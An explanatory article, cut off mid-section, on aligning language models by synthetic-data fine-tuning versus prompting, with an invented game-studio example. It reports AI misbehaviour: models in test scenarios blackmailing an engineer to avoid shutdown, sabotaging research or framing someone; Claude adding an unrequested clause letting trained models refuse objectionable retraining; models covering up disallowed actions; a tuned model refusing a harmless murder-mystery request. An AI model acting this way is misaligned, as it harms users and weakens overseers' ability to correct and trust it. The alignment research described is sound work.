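# Fine-tuning on synthetic alignment data or aligning by prompt: trade-offs when requirements change

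## Two places to put a requirement: the prompt and the weights

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that build products on one nearly always want it to behave in a particular way, such as refusing certain requests, keeping to a house style, or writing plainly for children. A requirement is a statement of how the model should behave, and a developer, an organization or a user may set it. The developer can write the requirement into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers, and leave the model unchanged. Or the developer can train the model further, these days often on examples written by another model, until it behaves that way without the instruction in its prompt. Many products use both methods, and the choice between them matters most when the requirement changes.

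An invented game studio gives its scriptwriters a writing assistant that may describe fights, blood and dead bodies, but not severed limbs. That rule comes almost directly from *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024), for which two professional red-teamers (people paid to provoke a model into bad behaviour) drafted realistic safety policies for several organizations, including a game developer. The studio then starts a second game, for children under twelve, a complication that the paper's benchmark lacks. The old rule is far too loose for the new game but still right for the old one, which the studio goes on developing, so the same assistant has to meet two contradictory requirements.

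### From a query to an answer

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and starts again. A very large set of numbers inside the model, its weights, determines those probabilities, and training sets the weights. Write *x* for the query ("Write the scene where the knight beats the troll"), *p* for the prompt that the studio has put in front of it, θ for the weights and *y* for the answer. Then

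$$y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x, p)$$

In words: the answer is a random draw from the distribution π that the weights define over all possible answers, given the query and the prompt. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, p) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, p, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. The notation follows Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, who write φ where *p* stands here. Changing *p* is prompting. Changing θ is fine-tuning.

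The query and the prompt have separate letters, but the model receives both in a single string of tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that a chat product gives each piece of text a role: system for the developer's instructions, user for the person typing, and assistant for the model's replies. A short template joins the pieces, with special markers between them, and the model continues the string from the marker that opens its own turn. The studio's rule, which is in the system prompt, therefore reaches the model the same way as the scriptwriter's request, and it takes precedence only if training has taught the model to give it precedence.

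A prompt can hold worked examples as well as instructions. Around the release of GPT-3 in 2020, developers found that a model could pick up a task from examples in its input with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) gives a typical result, in which GPT-3's accuracy on a set of trivia questions rose from 64.3% to 71.2% when the prompt included examples. The researchers who ran that test left open whether the examples taught the model something or only helped it recognize a kind of task it had met in training. In-context alignment applies the same method to behaviour, with the developer writing instructions and a few sample answers into the prompt instead of training the model.

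Ordinary products already rely a good deal on system prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the company starts every conversation in its Claude apps with one, partly to supply current information and partly to encourage certain behaviours, and revises it from time to time. Those revisions do not apply to developers who call the model through Anthropic's API. A studio that builds on the API gets θ and has to supply its own *p*.

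An edit to a shared prompt, good or bad, can spread very fast. In May 2025, a single unreviewed change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok pushed politically charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations (Dingler, 2026, *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*). In response, xAI said it would publish the prompts and require review of changes.

### Ways of changing the weights

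Fine-tuning trains an existing model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects queries with good answers, and training adjusts θ to make each token of the good answer more probable. The studio would need a stock of scenes written the way it wants them. People used to write most such examples, but models now write many of them. In Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe that Lambert describes, the first stage used about a million examples, drawn mainly from stronger models. Synthetic alignment data means model-written examples, critiques and preference judgements used for fine-tuning.

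In preference optimization, the developer supplies a better and a worse answer to each query, such as a duel that ends with a dropped sword and one that ends with a lost arm, and training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse. The common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), measures that shift against a frozen copy of the starting model. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, with a larger drop for the worse one. Some of the lost probability may go to behaviour that the training pairs never covered, though nobody knows how much this matters in practice.

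In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training moves θ so that highly rated answers become more likely. The rating is the reward, *r*. It can come from a program that checks the answer, from a second model trained on preferences (a reward model), or from a language model acting as judge. Because any such measure is imperfect, a model that maximizes it without restraint tends to end up with strange habits, and developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

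$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to it. The second term is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler), a measure of how far one model's output probabilities have moved from another's. To compute it, take the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one, and average these logarithms, weighting each by the new probability:

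$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when nothing has changed. Suppose the studio's assistant put a severed limb into half of its troll fights before training and a tenth of them afterwards. For that yes-or-no feature, the divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37. Real measurements apply the same arithmetic to tokens. Tiwari and colleagues use the divergence to measure drift, because models that drift further from their base tend to forget more of their earlier abilities.

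Fine-tuning takes far less computation than training the original model. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, Türkoğlu gives 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3. These figures exclude the cost of getting the data.

The developer also doesn't have to change all of θ. An adapter is a small set of added weights that can be trained, stored and swapped while the main model stays fixed. The usual kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) trained an adapter for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open model, using synthetic data derived from Wikipedia. They wanted a conversational tone that would suit a voice product. In their tests, a hundred training examples were enough to make a high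 share of the replies conversational. The studio could keep one adapter for each game and load whichever it needs, which would make fine-tuning more convenient, though still not as convenient as swapping prompts.

A prompt affects only the conversations that contain it, and the old behaviour returns when the developer removes it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which the model uses in every conversation, whatever the prompt.

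ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, which a system prompt switched on, and OpenAI rewarded its models during training for playing the part well. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the reward turned out to favour answers that mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. The company had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as creature words became more common there, they rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the prompt. Some answers that mentioned goblins also ended up in the fine-tuning data of a later model. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI traced the cause, so for that model's use in Codex, the company's coding tool, OpenAI put the requirement in the developer prompt, as an instruction to suppress the goblins. It also published a command that removes the instruction.

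Dingler describes prompting as a search within what a fixed model can do, and fine-tuning as a change to what it can do. That distinction doesn't quite fit requirements like the studio's, because a capable model can already write both the gory duel and the gentle one. The requirement concerns which one it writes, and the studio has a choice because changing either *p* or θ can influence that. Dingler also points out that developers still use a prompt to call a fine-tuned model.

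### A new rule, a new reward, a new user

"The requirements changed" can mean at least three things, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

The children's game brings a new rule. A rule, or policy, separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, and someone with authority over the product sets it. Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark from such rules, each written for one organization in about a page of plain language. The organizations include the game developer and a publisher in the Arab and Islamic regions that wants no alcoholic drinks in its stories. Some test requests deliberately combine things the rule allows with things it forbids, because a model that refuses every borderline request is not applying the rule correctly.

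A new reward is a different measure of a good answer. Suppose the studio has so far preferred the most vivid scene, and for young readers now prefers the one with the shortest sentences. This changes the ranking of the acceptable scenes without forbidding any of them. The scoring formula in Zhang and colleagues separates rules from rewards. It multiplies a helpfulness rating between 0 and 1 by +1 if the answer obeys the rule and by −1 if it breaks it, so a new rule flips the signs of scores while a new reward changes their sizes.

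The measure used as a reward is often a trained model, so the studio's choice between prompt and weights applies to it too. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *RewardAnything* that reward models usually learn from a fixed set of preferences, which ties them to one unstated idea of quality, and that gathering new preferences and retraining takes a lot of resources. They built a reward model that takes its scoring principle as text, in effect moving the changeable part from the model's weights into its prompt.

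New users also bring new requirements. One scriptwriter wants dry dialogue and hates puns, while a colleague wants three alternatives for every line. Each preference is small, but a product may have as many of them as it has users, all at once. Most people never write their preferences down, so the developer has to ask or infer. These preferences normally apply only within the rules, so a scriptwriter who loves gore can't override the studio's ban on severed limbs.

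### The question as the DRPO paper put it

In *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (November 2024), Singla, Wang and colleagues present DRPO, a method in which a language model automatically searches for a prompt that makes another model behave better. In their limitations section, they say that DRPO could also synthesize alignment data and be combined with fine-tuning for a further gain. But they value the method for how quickly it adapts when the reward changes or a user has their own requirements, and they leave the combination to future work.

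The paragraph is three sentences long and reports no experiment. It seems to assume that fine-tuning would reduce some of that adaptivity, which is plausible but needs evidence. It also leaves open whether a developer would train a model on data from a DRPO-prompted one and stop there, or keep optimizing prompts for the trained model each time the requirements change.

Researchers and developers defend four broad approaches, some of them older than the DRPO paper. The first is to train the requirement into the weights by having a model write examples of the wanted behaviour and fine-tuning on them. The second is to leave the weights alone and keep every requirement in the prompt, where the developer can read and edit it. The third, defended by Zhang and colleagues, is to fine-tune a model once on many different requirements so that it then follows whichever one the prompt contains. They write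 that "instead of aligning a fixed model, we align models to follow safety configs". The fourth, context distillation, is to find a prompt that works and then train the model to behave the same way without it.

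## The case for training requirements into the model with synthetic data

A requirement can matter in more situations than anyone can list in advance, and paying people to write good answers for even a fair sample of them is slow and costly. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives this as the reason for using model-written data instead. A model can write tens of thousands of requests, with answers, before human writers have finished a few dozen. An assistant trained on this data needs no reminder of the requirement in its prompt, so nobody can leave the reminder out by mistake, and the model doesn't have to process it before every answer.

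*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) argues that training can teach a model the reasons behind a requirement, and that the model then behaves better even in situations unlike any in its training data. If this is right, developers don't have to cover every situation in the training data. The paper's experiments at Anthropic support this for one group of serious failures, but they also include a clear case of training that did not carry over.

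### From a written principle to a fine-tuned model

The studio would first write down its principle, ideally with the reason for it. For the children's game, the principle might be that fights end with someone falling over, running away or giving up, because players under twelve should get the excitement without seeing anyone hurt. Kutasov and colleagues started from a much longer text, Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should think and behave. They split it into sections and generated examples for each.

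A model then invents the situations. It tends to repeat itself, so developers make it branch out in stages. In one of Anthropic's pipelines, Claude lists about a hundred types of document and splits these into several thousand subtypes before writing the documents. The studio's version would start with types of request (new scenes, rewrites of scenes from the older game, descriptions of weapons) and branch into particular ones, such as a writer asking for a scarier troll fight. Invented requests also tend to sound unnatural. Kutasov and colleagues, in their instructions for revising them, criticize users who say "Hi there", introduce themselves by name and explain too much in well-organized paragraphs. They also banned a list of common names, including Chen, Sarah and Emily, from the documents to avoid repetition.

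Next, the model drafts an answer to each request, with an instruction added to its system prompt to show the desired behaviour. A fresh copy of the model receives the request, the draft and the relevant part of the principles, and rewrites the answer to fit them better. For example, if the troll limps off with a bleeding knee in the draft, the rewrite might leave it stuck in the mud instead.

A judge or reward model then scores the answers, and the developer discards the weak ones. Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024), in *ALMA*, found a simple way to make such scores finer. Their judge rates answers from 0 to 10, but instead of taking the one number that the judge prints, they average all eleven numbers, weighted by the probability that the judge gives to each:

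$$s = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k \cdot P(k)$$

If the judge gives a scene a 5% chance of an 8, 70% of a 9 and 25% of a 10, the scene's score is the weighted average, 9.2. Dozens of drafts out of two hundred might otherwise tie at 9, and the decimals let the developer rank them. This change alone added 17 points on a standard test of judges.

In the last step, the developer fine-tunes the model on the surviving answers and leaves out the extra instruction that helped to produce them. With *x* for a request and *y\** for its revised answer, the new weights are

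$$\theta' = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{(x,\,y^*)} \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

The formula no longer includes the prompt *p*. Training makes the model likely to give the careful answer to the request alone, so the requirement is now encoded in the parameters θ.

### How the human share shrank

The critique-and-revision step comes from *Constitutional AI*, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. They gave a model requests designed to provoke harmful answers, had it criticize and rewrite its answers under principles drawn at random from a short list, and fine-tuned it on the rewrites. Later, they had a model choose the less harmful of two answers under such a principle, and used those choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. People still labeled preferences for helpfulness, but not for harmlessness.

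In June 2024, NVIDIA reported that its synthetic data pipeline had generated over 98% of the data used to align Nemotron-4 340B. The process also used about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half for supervised fine-tuning and half for reward model and preference training. That count understates the human work involved, because NVIDIA used Mixtral, another company's already aligned model, to write the requests, and Mixtral had its own training data.

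In ALMA, from Meta, Yasunaga and colleagues aligned a base model, one that has learned to continue text but has had no alignment training, without help from other models. People contributed 5,000 example answers and 4,000 scores for training the judge. From these, the base model (Llama 3, with 8 billion weights) generated a hundred million requests. In each round of training, the team took 50,000 requests, each from a different cluster, sampled 200 answers to each, and kept the best one. After ten rounds, the model averaged 8.22 across several chat benchmarks, against 8.25 for Meta's own aligned version of Llama 3, which had used millions of human annotations.

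Yasunaga and colleagues conclude that base models already have the knowledge they need to behave well, and that training mostly has to bring it out. Each round of ALMA requires generating and judging ten million answers, so the method saves much more human labour than computation.

### A model that writes its own questions and grades its own answers

*Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, October 2025) presents Self-Alignment Optimization, a method that uses no new human labels. It starts from a model that has already had some alignment training, mainly the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. The model plays a persona from a large public collection, say a retired nurse or a chess coach, and writes one question as that person. It then answers the question twice and judges which answer is better. Repeating this for 60,000 personas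 produces one pair of ranked answers for each.

The team trained on these pairs with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the starting model. For a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Here β is only a scaling factor, not the weight on the KL penalty. A long answer has a low total probability simply because it multiplies many numbers below one, and dividing by length corrects for that. With the team's settings of β = 10 and γ = 3, the winner has to lead by 0.3 in average log-probability per token before it clears the margin.

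On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, Gemma's win rate rose from 38.1% to 66.0%. The rise was smaller, from 51.1% to 69.2%, in the version of the benchmark that corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, so some of the improvement came from longer answers. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, the win rate rose from 40.8% to 54.3%. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed (74.28 to 74.41), although the score on school mathematics dropped by two points. A version of Gemma trained with the same algorithm on UltraFeedback, a widely used outside preference dataset, did about as well in chat but fell to 70.38 on the six tests.

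The gains levelled off quickly, which might matter most to a small developer. With 10,000 pairs, the win rate under a second judge rose from 39.25% to 74.06%, and it was around 72% with larger datasets.

These results concern general chat quality, though. The model judged responses by its own preferences, guided by four broad criteria, and no benchmark tested whether training could instil a rule that the model would not otherwise follow. Gemma has no particular reason to rate a troll fight lower for including a severed limb. The studio would have to write its rule into the judging instructions, and Yin and colleagues didn't test whether the method would then work as well.

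### Training on advice, and training on the test

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies acted as agents in fictional dilemmas, with access to tools such as email. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The 2026 study by Kutasov and colleagues targets this kind of behaviour and uses three similar tests, called honeypots. One tempts the model to commit blackmail, another to sabotage research and the third to frame someone for a crime.

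The proposed explanation for the misbehavior is a gap in the training data. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats without tools. When the model was put in charge of a mailbox, it seems to have treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. This explanation fits well with the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

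The obvious remedy was to generate thousands of similar dilemmas and train the model on transcripts in which it resisted the temptation, but this worked badly at first. The approximate results for Sonnet 4, averaged over the three tests, were as follows.

| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, temptation resisted | 30 million | 15% |
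| The same, with the answer reasoning about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

Every training transcript that led to the 15% result showed the right action. Sampling the answers again with an instruction to take ethics, openness and human decisions seriously, then removing that instruction before training, improved the result to 3%. In the new transcripts, the model discussed why the tempting action was wrong, whereas in many of the earlier ones it had avoided the action without discussing it.

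In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to act without human approval, because approvals are too slow to keep up with attacks. The assistant has no tools and no goal of its own to protect. It discusses the problem, declines to pick a threshold and suggests ways to speed up approvals. Training on three million tokens of these conversations improved honeypot scores as much as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas that resembled the test.

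On a separate automated assessment covering many kinds of misaligned behaviour, training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misalignment, but the advice-trained model had the best overall score of the experimental models. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include them. Released models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is stronger evidence.

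Training a model on near-copies of a test can fix its behavior on the test and little else, because the model only needs to learn what to do in one kind of scene, with a rival system, a threatened shutdown and a compromising email. Kutasov and colleagues consider this worse than useless for a broad fault, because the misbehavior score falls while the fault remains, and the developer loses a warning sign. Advice conversations share almost nothing with the tests except the reasoning, so the reasoning is most likely what carried over from training on them.

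The last row of the table shows that when Claude did not rewrite each answer with the constitution in view, the advice data left misbehaviour at 19%, barely better than no extra training. Using situations unlike the test was therefore not enough, and most of the benefit came from the quality of the answers. Skipping the revision of the users' questions mattered far less (2%).

The team also tried teaching the constitution through model-written documents, including blog posts, podcast transcripts, academic papers and short stories, which totaled hundreds of millions of tokens. Many of the stories showed an AI handling ordinary difficult conversations well and narrated its thoughts, but none were about the blackmail scenario. A base model trained on the documents and then on generic chats blackmailed in 19% of cases, compared with 65% without the documents. Models also learned the constitution's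 content better from documents than from chats with the same information. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models learn facts mainly from document-like text, while a chat full of unfamiliar claims may partly teach the assistant to make things up.

The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, when four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had been trained on the documents, went through the same harmlessness training. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises also helped more than one would expect. It made the honeypot scores improve faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

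Oddly, the trained models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", so they had not fully adopted the constitution as their own outlook, to the extent that a language model can have one. The experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models, and the team can't fully explain why several of the methods work.

This kind of training has not ended misbehaviour. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported "notable instances of unwanted behavior" by Claude and other AI systems, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic had been using the methods of *Teaching Claude Why* in its released models since Claude Opus 4.5. Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, wants the team's work to help trace the causes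 of such behaviour and predict how training will shape a model's alignment.

Kutasov and colleagues call their methods only part of the solution, so these incidents don't contradict them. In their experiments, training on the advice data carried over to unlike situations, while training on near-copies of the test did not. But a developer can't tell whether training has carried over from the training data, or from a good score on a test that resembles it. If the studio trained on fight scenes, it would need to test the assistant separately on something different, such as a hospital scene or a joke about sharks.

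### Faults in the generator and the judge

A model that writes its own training data tends to repeat itself. When Yin and colleagues asked Gemma for questions without giving it personas, 45.7% were repeats. Personas cut that to 0.7%, and the win rate after training rose from 62.5% to 72.3%. Repetition is easy to reduce, but lack of realism is harder to fix. NVIDIA had one model answer both invented requests and real ones from a public collection of chats. The model's answers to the invented requests scored as more helpful on average, most likely because those requests were easier. NVIDIA mixed real requests into its data.

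Errors can also accumulate when a model learns from its own output and then produces the next batch of training data. Yasunaga and colleagues warn that sampling answers only from the latest version of the model may reinforce made-up statements. ALMA therefore takes a third of its answers from the latest version and the rest from two early ones. In each round, it also uses new requests and restarts training from the base model on all the data so far. Earlier methods had typically stopped improving after three rounds.

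Such precautions do little against a fault that nobody is looking for, such as OpenAI's goblins. *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026) describes a more worrying case, which Lundqvist calls highly anecdotal. Lundqvist was using Claude Opus 5.5 to generate training documents that would make a model accept human correction even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause nobody had requested to the prompts that generated the documents, allowing a model to decline a change it finds abhorrent. After training, the model's consent to objectionable retraining stayed at zero however much data it had seen, although the technique worked for the other beliefs Lundqvist tried to instil. This is a single user's experience, but the mechanism is plausible, since one sentence in a generating prompt can affect every document it produces.

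The model that judges the synthetic data matters even more than the model that writes it. Yin and colleagues trained Gemma on data from every combination of Gemma and Llama 3 as writer and judge. The win rate was about 73% or 74% when Gemma judged the data, whichever model had written the answers, and about 34% when Llama did, which was below the untrained model's 39.3%. Kutasov and colleagues similarly got worse results when they filtered transcripts with the preference model Anthropic used for ordinary training than when they used a language model with explicit instructions about what to look for.

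A model that grades its own answers may also reward its own habits. Yin and colleagues reply that three other judges, all large open models, also preferred the trained Gemma, each by more than 25 points. That rules out a quirk of one judge, but not a preference that language models share, plausibly for longer answers. On plain win rate, Gemma's own verdicts made far better training data than GPT-4o's (74% against 53%), but after correction for length the gap shrank to seven points, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini came out slightly ahead of Gemma. In ALMA, Yasunaga and colleagues used 4,000 of their 9,000 human labels on the judge. As a similar precaution, the studio's writers could score a few hundred scenes for the judge to learn from, which would probably help more than writing scenes themselves.

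Training also makes requirements harder to change. Suppose the studio decides that scraped knees are fine in the children's game after all. Every rewritten scene that avoided them now trains the model to follow the old rule, so someone has to regenerate the data, train again and repeat the tests. Defenders of training can answer that the studio can reuse the pipeline, because a person edits the principle and machines do most of the rest.

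AI agents can now also do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known failures, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and data, and tested them in runs of about half an hour on a single data-centre chip. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. They also held up on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in simulated conversations that probed for bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. So optimizing against tests does not always produce the narrow result that Kutasov and colleagues got from their near-copies.

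However, public benchmarks cover those ten failures but not scraped knees, so the studio would have to build its own test before any agent could improve on it, and revise the test whenever the rule changed. Faster retraining also doesn't solve the problem of two games with opposite rules. One set of weights can't produce both the gory duel and the gentle one from the same bare request, so the studio would still need separate adapters, or at least the name of the game in the prompt.

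## The case for keeping requirements in the prompt

If the studio keeps its requirements in the prompt, both games can use the same weights, each with its own page of rules. If someone later decides to allow scraped knees, a writer can change one sentence without regenerating data or retraining the model, and the new rule applies from the next conversation. Everyone at the studio can also read the current rules.

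Few people would dispute any of that, but they disagree about whether the new sentence will change the scenes as thoroughly as training would. Defenders of prompting think it usually can, because they believe fine-tuning teaches a model very little. Pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, already includes plenty of children's books and horror novels, so the prompt only has to determine which kind of duel the model writes.

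### What pretraining already supplies

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues set out the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small training set should be enough. They fine-tuned a large model on 1,000 varied requests, all answered in the style of a helpful assistant, and it held up surprisingly well against ChatGPT.

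A thousand examples is still fine-tuning, so this supports the hypothesis only indirectly. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a fine-tuned model, Llama 2 7B Chat, answer 1,000 requests. At each token, they gave the untuned base model the preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and the openings of refusals.

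These percentages measure how often fine-tuning changes a token, which is a poor guide to how much depends on that token. When a request is dangerous, the model chooses between "Sure" and "Sorry" only once, at the start, and that choice largely determines the rest of the answer. In the troll fight, the token after "The knight cut off the troll's" determines whether the troll loses an arm or a beard. A model could choose the tokens the studio wants 99% of the time and still break the rule in every scene. The base model also had a strong hint, because it was given the tuned model's answer up to each token.

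The hypothesis is also vague about what counts as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned it into something measurable. For a task *T*, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define the complexity of the task as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

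This is the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, some training data or the weights of an adapter, and all of these count toward its length in bits. The hypothesis is then that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the reported figures are upper bounds from the methods tried.

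Some of those bounds are very low. On a test of school mathematics, the untuned models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on their own, and a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. The shortest useful programs were generally prompts, which gave modest gains. Higher scores required training data, and the longest programs on the curve, which scored highest, were adapters. In models that had already been through ordinary fine-tuning, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. That fine-tuning had included training data for the tests, which may explain part of the effect. The tasks were also limited to mathematics, translation and checkable instructions, which are not very similar to a requirement such as a ban on severed limbs.

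Lambert and other critics had objected that scores on many tasks keep rising with far more fine-tuning than the hypothesis would suggest. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), Chen, Perin and colleagues added that earlier studies had shown only that superficial methods work to a certain degree. They retrained only a model's final output layer and found that reasoning tasks needed more than that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that retraining this layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. They answer Lambert's objection by arguing that the claim itself should state the target score, because a task can be easy to do fairly well but very hard to do perfectly.

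That seems right, and it gives the studio a more useful question, which is whether a prompt can keep severed limbs out of 99.99% of scenes. The hypothesis doesn't settle this, though a prompt might easily keep them out of 98%.

### Three examples instead of fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues used their findings to build URIAL, a prompting method that places the same 1,011 tokens before every query to a base model. This prompt contains general instructions about being helpful, honest and harmless, then three questions with answers. One is about renewable energy, one asks how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and one asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers are friendly and well organized, and the last one discourages the user from harming the friend.

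On 1,000 requests, with OpenAI models scoring answers from 1 to 5, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 4.63 when prompted with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for its maker's fine-tuned version. Llama 2 70B with URIAL also beat its tuned version, by 4.74 to 4.67, but the weaker Llama 2 7B did not (4.33 against 4.47). Fine-tuning also made Llama 2 70B refuse to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, which would be a problem for a game studio. Lin and colleagues still expect that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may need fine-tuning.

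The result did not hold up well on another benchmark. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared nine base models prompted with URIAL with their official tuned versions on MT-Bench, which follows each question with a second one and scores answers out of 10. The tuned version had the higher average every time. The gap was small for Llama 2 70B (7.11 against 7.20) but large for GPT-4 (6.50 against 8.99). Most of GPT-4's loss came in the second turn, where the base model's score dropped to 5.04.

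Official tuned models were trained on far more than three examples, so Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples. With Mistral 7B, the two methods did about equally well on the first question with up to 50 examples. With Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to catch up. Adding examples to the prompt stopped helping after about 30, while adding training data kept helping. Fine-tuning did clearly better on follow-up questions, partly because every example in the prompt stopped after one answer. When the team extended URIAL's examples to two turns, Llama's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

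Zhao and colleagues also found that Mistral's scores hardly changed when they removed the written instructions from URIAL and kept only the examples. An untuned model seems to imitate the answers in its prompt much more than it obeys the rules there. If the studio used such a model, it would probably have to rewrite its example scenes, as well as the rule itself, whenever a rule changed.

### How DRPO searches for a prompt

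URIAL uses a fixed prompt that people wrote by hand. In DRPO, Singla and colleagues have a language model write the prompt. The method improves the example answers first, then the system prompt.

The process begins with 16 example queries, half harmful requests and half ordinary questions. GPT-4 Turbo scores the answer to each query, comments on it, and rewrites it using the comments, five times in a row. Any model can use the finished examples. When a query arrives, the system adds the two most similar examples to the prompt.

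DRPO starts with a system prompt something like "You are a helpful assistant" and improves it by beam search, which keeps only the best few candidates at each step. At each of 20 steps, the target model answers a query under the current prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers and writes three revisions of each prompt. DRPO keeps the two best candidates, so a full search covers about 120 prompts. Its instructions call for a prompt that suits all kinds of queries and has no more than eight bullet points.

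The criteria change with the query, which is why the method's name includes "dynamic rewarding". GPT-4 Turbo picks between two and five from a list of 14, including clarity, depth, empathy and safety, or proposes new ones. The reward for an answer *y* to a query *q* is the plain average of its scores on the chosen criteria, $\mathcal{R}_q$:

$$R(y \mid \mathcal{R}_q) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}_q|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}_q} r(y)$$

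Suppose the studio runs DRPO for the children's game, and the query is "Write the scene where the knight beats the troll". GPT-4 Turbo might select compliance, creativity and safety as the scoring criteria. In the first answer, the troll limps away with a bleeding knee. The answer scores 3 for compliance, 4 for creativity and 2 for safety, so *R* = (3 + 4 + 2)/3 = 3. After critical comments about the blood, the revised system prompt includes a line about ending fights without injuries. Under the new prompt, the troll gets stuck in the mud instead, the scores are 5, 4 and 5, and *R* rises to 4.67.

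However, an average is a poor way to enforce a rule. A brilliant scene with a severed arm might score 5, 5 and 2, which averages 4. A duller, safer scene that scored 4, 4 and 3 would average only 3.67, so the search would select the scene with the severed arm. Zhang and colleagues' scoring formula avoids this by giving any rule-breaking answer a negative score. DRPO would need a similar change before the studio could trust it with a strict rule.

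### What the DRPO results show

Singla and colleagues tested the method on the 1,000 requests that Lin and colleagues compiled. GPT-4 Turbo scored the answers to 800 of them from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The other 200 test safety. The averages for the three pairs of models were as follows.

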